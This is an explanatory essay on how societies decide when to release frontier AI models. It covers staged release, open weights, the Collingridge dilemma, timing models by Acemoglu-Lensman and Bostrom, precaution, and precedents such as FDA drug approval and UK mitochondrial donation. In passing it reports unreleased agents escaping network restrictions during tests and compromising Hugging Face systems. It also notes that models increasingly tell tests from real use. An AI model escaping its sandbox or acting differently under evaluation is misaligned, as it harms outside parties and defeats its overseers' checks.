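# How to decide which AI technologies to introduce, when, and how fast

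## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Every society has some way of deciding which new technologies come into use, when, and in whose hands. A public authority usually has to approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, while companies decide for themselves whether to release most software and deal with complaints afterwards. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been treated as software, but it is now capable enough that governments, scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies are arguing over whether that approach still suits it. The decision is hard partly because a technology is easy to change before people know its effects and much harder to change once they do, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

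The argument is mostly about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a computer program that has learned from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating text, writing software and solving graduate-level mathematics problems. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that the company OpenAI built around several such models.

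Suppose a company builds a model called Kestrel. Somebody can say yes or no at six points between the first plan and the model's retirement, and these decisions differ greatly in how much the company can undo afterwards.

### From training run to withdrawal

The company first decides whether to train Kestrel. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, engineers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the engineers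 then refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want. Some of that work concerns alignment, the tendency of a model to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values.

Whoever approves the training run is partly guessing, since models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers did not predict. But the approval is easy to reverse, though the money already spent is lost. The company can stop halfway, or finish and delete the weights, usually without having changed anything outside the company. There are exceptions because developers also train and test models as agents, systems that take actions on a computer with little human oversight, and those actions can affect systems outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, unreleased agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests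 got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Once Kestrel is trained, the company's own staff will want to use it. Before they do, the company can run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. These tests are useful, but Bengio and colleagues warn that performance in them does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use.

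Internal use is easy to overlook because customers never see it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described the governance of such use as apparently absent. If Kestrel helps to build its successor, and that successor helps to build another, the company is moving towards recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI systems building more capable AI systems without human involvement. The company can switch Kestrel off in an afternoon, but undoing Kestrel's work would take far longer, because the code it wrote is spread through the company's systems and a successor built with its help may have inherited its mistakes.

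Next the company might offer Kestrel to a few dozen selected partners, perhaps banks and makers of widely used software, so that they can find and fix their own security holes before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic did something like this with its Mythos model under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. Widening access group by group, with checks in between, is called staged release. The company knows each partner and can cancel its access, though the partner will keep what it has already learned.

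General release opens Kestrel to anyone with an account. Even then the weights can stay on computers that the company controls, while customers send in requests through an app or a programming interface. This leaves the company with real power over its product: it can correct a fault for every user at once, close an abusive account, or shut the whole service. The answers already given are out of reach, though, and so in part is the ability behind them. A competitor can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, a technique called distillation, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples to produce a highly capable model this way. (They started from a model that somebody had already trained, so this is a cheap way to catch up and no way to get ahead.)

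A developer cannot take back a decision to publish a model's weights. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Researchers can therefore study the model properly, a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company, and people with little money can adapt it to a language that the developer ignored. Users can also remove the safeguards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which will deter casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it or pass it on, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. Theft of the weights would have much the same result without the developer having decided to release them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

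At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, according to an estimate cited by Bengio and colleagues. If that gap holds, a company that keeps Kestrel's weights to itself delays the free circulation of Kestrel's abilities by about a year, because by then another developer will probably have published a model as good. That delay may be worth having, but people who argue about open weights often treat it as a permanent ban.

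Withdrawal is the last decision, and its effect depends on the earlier ones. If Kestrel runs only on the company's machines, the company can turn it off, which cuts off customers who built businesses on it. If the weights are public, the company can withdraw its support and endorsement but little else. A withdrawal need not be final. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026, says the US government revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, over security fears. By the end of November, Anthropic had issued updates to its Fable line, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

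A company can turn a "no" into a "yes" next month but cannot always do the reverse, which makes "no" the safer answer on releasing the weights. For the other decisions, waiting can also do irreversible harm. If Kestrel would have sped up the search for a treatment, a later "yes" does not help the patients who died in the meantime. The process is also less tidy than the six points suggest. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier, more routine ones, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor, can make it inevitable.

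### Whether, when, to whom, and how fast

People who argue about Kestrel are likely to treat four separate decisions as one. The first is whether a system with its abilities should come into use at all. The second is when to release it, which could be this month or after another half a year of testing. The third is who should get it, which could be software makers, hospitals, citizens of one country or everybody. The fourth is how soon the next model should follow. A society could time Kestrel's release perfectly and still be in trouble if a much stronger successor arrived eleven weeks later, before anyone had learned much from Kestrel.

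These questions can have different answers. Someone may reasonably want Kestrel in hospitals tomorrow, its weights never published, and no work on a successor for a year. That view doesn't fit into a debate where people can only be for or against "releasing AI".

News coverage regularly blurs these distinctions. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The headline is about speed, but the request was largely about who would get the model. In November, Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News put both under a headline about pausing releases, although holding back a release affects when customers get the current models and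 postponing training affects how soon the next generation exists.

Whether to build a technology is the decision a single company is least able to make for everyone else. If Kestrel's developer gives up, its competitors carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points to the number of capable developers as a reason to focus less on that decision. He holds that the size of the risk depends on how AI is built, so asking only whether to build it is a mistake. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which does not make it wrong. Others in the industry have recently reopened the question for the most extreme systems. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable "superintelligence" should become relative to people (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

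### Release is an event, diffusion is a process

Release makes a model available to people outside its developer. Diffusion is the spread of the released technology into use by households and firms, and it happens at a different pace. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than the personal computer had. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. Differences in release dates are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, because a developer can offer the same model in dozens of countries on the same day. Income, internet access, language and habit are likelier explanations.

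The distinction affects what a decision about release can accomplish. Some dangers need almost no diffusion. One competent criminal group with access to Kestrel may be enough for a serious cyberattack, so the release date matters a great deal for that danger. Effects on employment, or on how well students learn to think, build up only as millions of people change what they do, so a society that is paying attention has time to respond after release. Most of the benefits also come slowly, because they depend on adoption. For example, a model can't help cure patients until hospitals trust it enough to use it.

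Different people also control release and diffusion. The developer can set Kestrel's release date, but nobody sets the date of its diffusion, because diffusion consists of many small decisions by school heads, hospital boards, bank compliance officers and people trying it in their spare time. Each of them can decline to use Kestrel but can't prevent its release.

### Building, checking and stopping

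In most countries, the developer decides whether and when to release a model because the law has not given that decision to anyone else. Bengio and colleagues write that AI risk management is still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into legal duties. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out what a company plans to do as its models grow more capable, and the company can revise its framework later.

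The United States is harder to classify. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that an executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. An analysis in Just Security holds that the president could not have imposed such a scheme without authority from Congress. But by July two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration dictated which companies could have the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration gives no approvals. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation had said much the same in June. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the government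 had not published its framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues divide the question of who decides into three parts: who can build, who can check, and who has the authority to stop. In their account, different parties hold these powers, and no structure connects them. Kestrel's developer builds it and decides what happens to it. Independent evaluators can examine it if the developer gives them access, and they can issue warnings, but they cannot delay its release. Investors could withhold money but more often reward speed. Governments can regulate only within their own borders, while the competition is international.

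Rosenbacke and colleagues also set a demanding standard for calling any of this control. An identifiable person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and must answer for failing to do so. By that standard, when someone gets involved matters as much as what powers they have. An evaluator who first sees Kestrel a week after the company has published its weights can still check it thoroughly, but it is too late to stop the release.

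As of October 2026, they knew of no frontier laboratory that had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Their paper argues from fifty historical precedents and does not survey the laboratories systematically, and three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Still, a laboratory could refute the claim simply by naming such a person. The American reports also complicate the claim, because if officials do decide who is on the customer list, then someone outside the company can hold back a release, under rules that the public has not seen.

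Amodei seems to think this authority is missing. On 30 November 2026 he asked for legislation letting the US government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wants developers to assess the risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Kestrel would then first face an outside constraint on its decision at the start of training, when it can still reverse almost everything.

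## Can anyone know the right moment to release a technology?

People know least about Kestrel at the start of training, when Amodei's proposal would first apply, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A year after general release, they would know far more, but banks and hospitals would already have built Kestrel into their work.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but change is difficult. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge thought change becomes hard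 because other technologies grow up around an established one, so changing it means changing them too.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge saw no hope of solving this problem through better prediction, because people cannot even list a new technology's possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that many effects appear only once people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built their habits around it. Specialists can be badly wrong even when forecasting a single number. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

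Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they didn't depend on any one. He also preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with his answer to it.

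Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it without the predictions that Collingridge had given up on. In 1908, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. The money might also achieve very little if the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy makes the more modest proposal that at least some of the versions of a technology under development should be easy to correct. He also thinks the dilemma exaggerates people's ignorance. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of adopting electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

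The objection about cost applies well to cars but less well to Kestrel. Its developer can know, without foreseeing any harm, that it can switch off a model on its own machines but can't recall published weights. It does have to keep checking whether it can still withdraw a hosted model, because that gets harder as customers come to rely on it.

### What a wait is worth

Suppose that releasing Kestrel now would immediately bring society a benefit of 10, measured in billions of dollars or anything else people care about. There is a 90% chance that Kestrel is safe and later brings a further 100, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe and causes a loss of 500. Society could instead wait for one period and give up the first 10.

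| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 50 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 | 90 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Release now, with a way back that limits the loss to 20 | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 | 98 |

If waiting reveals whether Kestrel is safe, it is worth 90, because society can then drop an unsafe Kestrel. If waiting reveals nothing, society faces the same gamble one period later and has lost 10. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more option value. Here it is 50, the difference between 90 and 40. But if society can undo the release with little loss, releasing at once is worth 98, which is more than waiting is worth even when it reveals everything. So waiting is better when the harm is irreversible and society learns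 something from the wait, and both conditions must hold.

The decision often doesn't depend on the 90%, which looks like the kind of number Collingridge thought nobody could have. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better than releasing immediately whenever the chance that Kestrel is unsafe exceeds 2%, provided the wait reveals for certain whether it is safe. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% should therefore both wait. The test doesn't have to be perfect either. With the original 10% chance of danger, a test that never fails a safe model needs to catch only a little more than one in five unsafe models. But a test might not catch even that many if Kestrel can tell it is being tested.

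Releasing now is better than waiting, even if we would learn everything by waiting, when the immediate benefit is above 50 instead of 10. That could easily be true of a treatment for a common fatal disease. A rival can also remove the advantage of waiting by releasing something similar in the meantime.

In 2023 prominent figures in AI signed an open letter calling for a pause on large models. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* argues about this proposal that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms" while the pause lasts. If nobody can learn anything in that time, only people who are already very worried have a reason to stop. A pause on Kestrel would therefore need a list of questions and some prospect of answering them.

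### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. If a disaster does come, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

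In the simplest case, where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a planner who wants the best for society should switch a sector over when

N − O > h × s × [O/(r − k) + (d − 1) × N/(r − g)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes (h) times the chance that the sector is then stuck (s) times everything a stuck sector loses from then on. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output, which would have grown at rate k, and suffers the damage, minus what the new technology still produces. The damage is d times the new technology's output, and both grow at rate g. The planner discounts the future at rate r.

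When the potential damage is large, faster progress in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, although the effect can be the reverse in the early years. As g rises towards r, the last term grows without limit. The damage would also grow faster, and a short delay gives up little of the total benefit when most of the benefits lie far ahead.

To illustrate their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk (human extinction or a comparably final outcome) in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman also include lesser harms. They assume the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and leave half the sectors that use the technology stuck with it. They use a discount rate of 4%. With these assumptions, full adoption should take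 about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

The condition also applies to single sectors, such as one where the damage would be three times output. At the slower rate of improvement, and with the chance of disaster still at 20%, that sector should switch only if the new technology is more than four times as productive as the old. At the faster rate, no productivity advantage justifies switching until the perceived chance of disaster falls below 4%, which takes about 36 years without a disaster.

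These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. When the damage grows at 3.8% a year and the planner discounts at 4%, a permanent loss counts as much as 500 years of losses at the current level. If the damage is smaller than what the sector produces with the new technology, the main result reverses, and faster progress calls for faster adoption.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, and learns just as much with one sector using the technology as with all of them. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early use might teach people about the risks, which would be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors first. If Collingridge was right that many effects appear only through use, a society could wait decades without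 getting the evidence it needs, because it isn't using the technology.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform, for instance, might profit from AI-written disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A government could tax early use, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Both measures target diffusion, so they can restrain a bank or a hospital but not a criminal who has downloaded Kestrel's weights.

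### How long to wait for superintelligence

Waiting can lose lives as well as output. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could save a great many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

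In his first calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, if the launch does not kill everyone. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If people would live 60 more years with superintelligence instead of 1,400, that limit falls to 33%.

The next version lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Society should keep waiting, roughly, as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch. The best delay in years is

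(1/c) × ln[p × (m + c)/(m − n)]

where p is the risk today, c is the rate at which research lowers it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, society should launch immediately. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, c is about 0.105 and the best delay is eight months.

The answer also depends on how people value future life. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

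| Assumption added | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | launch now | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year of delay | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

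The middle column shows why a launch date is hard to calculate. The danger and the pace of research are the same in every row, yet the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to more than four years. The rows differ only in what people value, so better safety research could not settle which delay is right.

Bostrom's more elaborate model is more useful in practice. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow as the easier problems run out. Under many starting assumptions, the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing,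 rather than set a date in advance. These tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if whoever is in charge is willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

All these results count only the interests of people who are alive now. A reader commenting under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that this choice determines the answer in advance, because it lets humanity gamble almost everything on long lives for the present generation. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this view correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. In a 2003 paper, he argued that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be right so long as they reduce the risk of extinction. Other readers pointed out that the life-expectancy calculation leaves out outcomes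 that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause later when it would help. Or computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI afterwards advances in a sudden, more dangerous jump.

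### Who has to prove what

People who must decide about Kestrel this month cannot wait for economists to agree on a discount rate, so they need a default for cases where the evidence is missing.

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to introduce a technology. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version keeps a technology out of use until its developers have shown that it will do no harm. The case for precaution is strongest when the damage would be permanent and fall mostly on people other than the developer. If Kestrel might help someone make a pathogen, its developer is best placed to find out, but has less reason to look hard if it can release the model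 either way.

The main objection to the precautionary principle is that refusing a technology can also do serious harm. When a regulator delays a good drug, people die whom it could have saved, though the victims rarely know that the delay harmed them. Taken literally, the strict version of the principle would rule out nearly everything, including many safety measures, because nobody can prove beforehand that a technology has no effects that appear only with use. The Rio version avoids this problem, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much protection is worth its cost.

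Permissionless innovation is the opposite default. People may try new technologies without asking first, and courts, competitors and lawmakers deal with the harms that occur. The best argument for it starts from the same ignorance that motivates precaution. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, regulators can't either, and the way to find out is to let many people try it. Many imagined harms will never happen, and users will find benefits that nobody would have thought to list when applying for approval. Collingridge's preference for small, correctable steps fits this view fairly well.

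But the approach relies on people surviving their mistakes and being able to correct them, so it works badly when the first serious mistake is permanent. It also works badly when the trial is large. A company that offers Kestrel to hundreds of millions of people on one day isn't running a cautious experiment, even if each of them is free to stop using it.

Nor does dealing with harm afterwards leave innovation untouched. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Liability is one of the main remedies on which permissionless innovation depends, so its supporters cannot treat chilled investment as a cost of precaution alone. (Patent counts do not reveal how many useful implants patients missed, of course.)

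A society can set different defaults for different decisions. A hospital that wants to use a hosted Kestrel to draft routine letters can reasonably try it and stop if it works badly. Precaution is much easier to justify before publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can undo that decision later.

### Changing the order of arrival

A society can also try to change which technology arrives first. In 2002, Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Suppose scientists develop a much faster way to make vaccines before AI models can help novices make pathogens. The AI models would then be less dangerous, even if they arrived no later. Giving defenders early access to Kestrel applies the same idea on a small scale.

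The approach is attractive partly because it does not require everyone to agree to stop. A government or charity can pay for vaccine research while AI companies carry on as before. But someone has to know which technologies are protective, which raises Collingridge's problem with prediction again. The same ability often both protects and endangers people. A model that finds security holes for the engineers who repair them can find the same holes for attackers, so the outcome depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act. A two-month head start is of little use to a hospital that takes six months to install a software update.

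Protection can also encourage people to take more risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the risks humanity faces while it waits, and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. If such an actor gets a technique that makes its system safer, it may launch sooner, and the world may end up no safer.

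## How were earlier technologies approved, delayed or refused?

For decades, governments have used institutions with very different powers to decide when to allow new technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market. In Britain, Parliament and a fertility regulator shared the decision about when doctors could offer mitochondrial donation, in which a child inherits a little DNA from a third person. The US Congress ended the development of a supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it. For two decades, Congress also ran the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies but could not stop any.

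| | US drug approval | Mitochondrial donation | Supersonic airliner | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The FDA | Parliament, then a regulator | Congress | Congress, with the office's advice |
| Evidence | Trials run by the maker | Four scientific reviews and public consultation | Noise tests, cost forecasts, testimony | The office's own studies |
| Power | Keep a drug off the market | License each clinic and approve each patient | Stop paying | None |
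| Time | Years of trials, then up to about a year of review | Seven years from technique to first licence | Eight years from launch to refusal | Sometimes over 18 months per report |
| Cost | Fewer new drugs, though how many is disputed | Years of waiting for affected families | About $1 billion, with no aircraft | Up to $21 million a year |

### Medicines and the burden of proof

Under a 1938 law, an American drug maker had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to submit their plans for human trials in advance. It also removed the time limit, so a new drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

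A drug's maker usually tests it on people in three phases. It gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to look for harm and find a tolerable dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it helps, and then to hundreds or thousands more, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. After an initial 60-day check, the FDA now aims to decide on most new compounds within ten months, or six if the drug might be a major improvement. If the agency misses the target, the drug stays off the market.

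After approving a drug, the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects, and it can demand new warnings or withdraw the drug. It needs this power because the trials done before approval miss some side effects. Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, after five years of sales, when a further trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

The 1962 rules made new drugs much more expensive to bring to market. For example, Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about a new product in 1938, 430 pages about another in 1958 and about 72,000 pages about an anaesthetic in 1968, according to Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972.

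Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined whether the new law had benefited patients enough to justify its drawbacks. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new compounds a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs had depended, before the law changed, on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He used this relationship to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year under the old law, so he attributed the entire fall to the new one.

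Peltzman found little evidence that companies had been fooling doctors into buying useless drugs. If they had, he reasoned, demand for a new drug would have dropped over the next few years as doctors found out, but it hardly did. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman put the savings from avoiding ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year, but consumers lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. These figures leave out any gain in safety, which Peltzman treated separately.

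Grabowski and colleagues object that, under this method, everything the equation does not explain counts as an effect of regulation. Chemists may already have found the easier drugs. Companies might have adopted newer and more expensive safety tests anyway, to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies into caution, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing. Compounds introduced in the previous five years made up 20% of drug sales in 1961 but only 5.5% in 1971, which makes it hard to believe the FDA's first defence, that only unimportant drugs had disappeared.

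Comparing the United States with Britain gives a rough test of how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new American drugs. British chemists faced the same scientific limits and British doctors had prescribed thalidomide, but Britain regulated drugs differently. Companies introduced slightly more new drugs in the United States than in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971. The law probably caused much of the American decline but not all of it, because approvals had also fallen in England, France and Germany, according to an FDA commissioner quoted by Grabowski and colleagues.

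Another drawback, which Seidman identified in 1977, was that the FDA either kept a drug off the market or allowed it with almost no control over how doctors used it. This approach was very poorly suited to drugs that help some patients and injure others. The agency can now attach conditions to a risky drug, such as special training for the doctors who prescribe it.

The Covid-19 vaccines showed that much of the usual wait is avoidable. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The companies had overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another, and had begun making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The FDA then reviewed their application in three weeks. In an emergency, the law lets the agency accept weaker evidence than usual, as long as it shows that a product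 may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For vaccines, the agency also demanded a large trial (Pfizer's had about 43,000 participants) and at least two months of follow-up for half the people in it.

According to *Peltzman Revisited*, the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines brought unprecedented net benefits because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health. But this example favours speed because the vaccines worked. The FDA also used its emergency power in March 2020 to allow hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients, then revoked the permission in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to help them.

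### Mitochondrial donation in stages

Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. About one baby in 5,000 has mutations in this DNA that can cause severe, incurable disease. To prevent a mother from passing them on, doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA, which determines traits such as height and hair colour, from a fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria.

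In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose regulations allowing mitochondrial donation, and by 2010 researchers at Newcastle University had developed the technique. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, then convened a panel of scientists with no commercial interest in the outcome. The panel reviewed the evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Meanwhile the HFEA and the Department of Health consulted the public, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics examined the ethics.

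The House of Commons debated the regulations on 3 February 2015. According to Hansard (2015), the official record of debates, opponents complained that scientists had not finished the safety experiments the panel had recommended, and that 90 minutes was too short for such a decision. They also disputed the government's claim that the technique was not genetic modification. The government's working definition counted only changes to nuclear DNA, although the HFEA had once described the technique as genetically modifying an embryo.

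The health minister, Jane Ellison, replied that the panel had found nothing to suggest that the technique was unsafe, and that some things "can only be known when we take the next step". She was right that experiments on embryos could not show how the children would fare, which is Collingridge's problem again. But opponents could fairly answer that scientists could complete the unfinished experiments first. The Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, according to the UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). Three weeks later the House of Lords voted by 280 to 48 against blocking them, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015).

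The vote did not start any treatment, so the opponents got part of what they wanted. The HFEA advised clinics to wait for a fourth review, which examined the outstanding experiments in 2016 (HFEA, *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment*). The panel found that less than 2% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA came across with the nucleus, though it could not rule out that this share would grow later. It recommended the technique only for women who were unlikely to have a healthy child through the existing method of testing embryos. One HFEA committee then had to approve the clinic, and another had to approve each patient. The Newcastle clinic received the first licence in 2017.

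Parliament had therefore decided whether Britain would use the technique, and left the regulator, the HFEA, to decide when to begin and with whom. This let the HFEA use evidence that did not exist when MPs voted.

The HFEA had approved 35 patients for mitochondrial donation by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). Newcastle Hospitals reported that month that 22 women had undergone the procedure (the HFEA put the number at 25) and that seven had given birth to eight babies, all healthy at birth. Doctors found no trace of the mothers' mutations in five of the babies. In the other three, the affected DNA made up at most 20% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood or urine, and symptoms appear only above 80%. Three of the eight babies had early health problems, which the doctors do not attribute to the technique.

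These are good results, but eight children are too few to reveal a rare harm, and the doctors plan to offer check-ups until the children are five. The Progress Educational Trust sees the 20% figure as a hint that the mother's mitochondria can increase their share, which is the risk the panel could not rule out. Outsiders also waited a long time for this information. According to Scientific American, the *Guardian* revealed the first births in 2023, but few details of the children's health came out before 2025.

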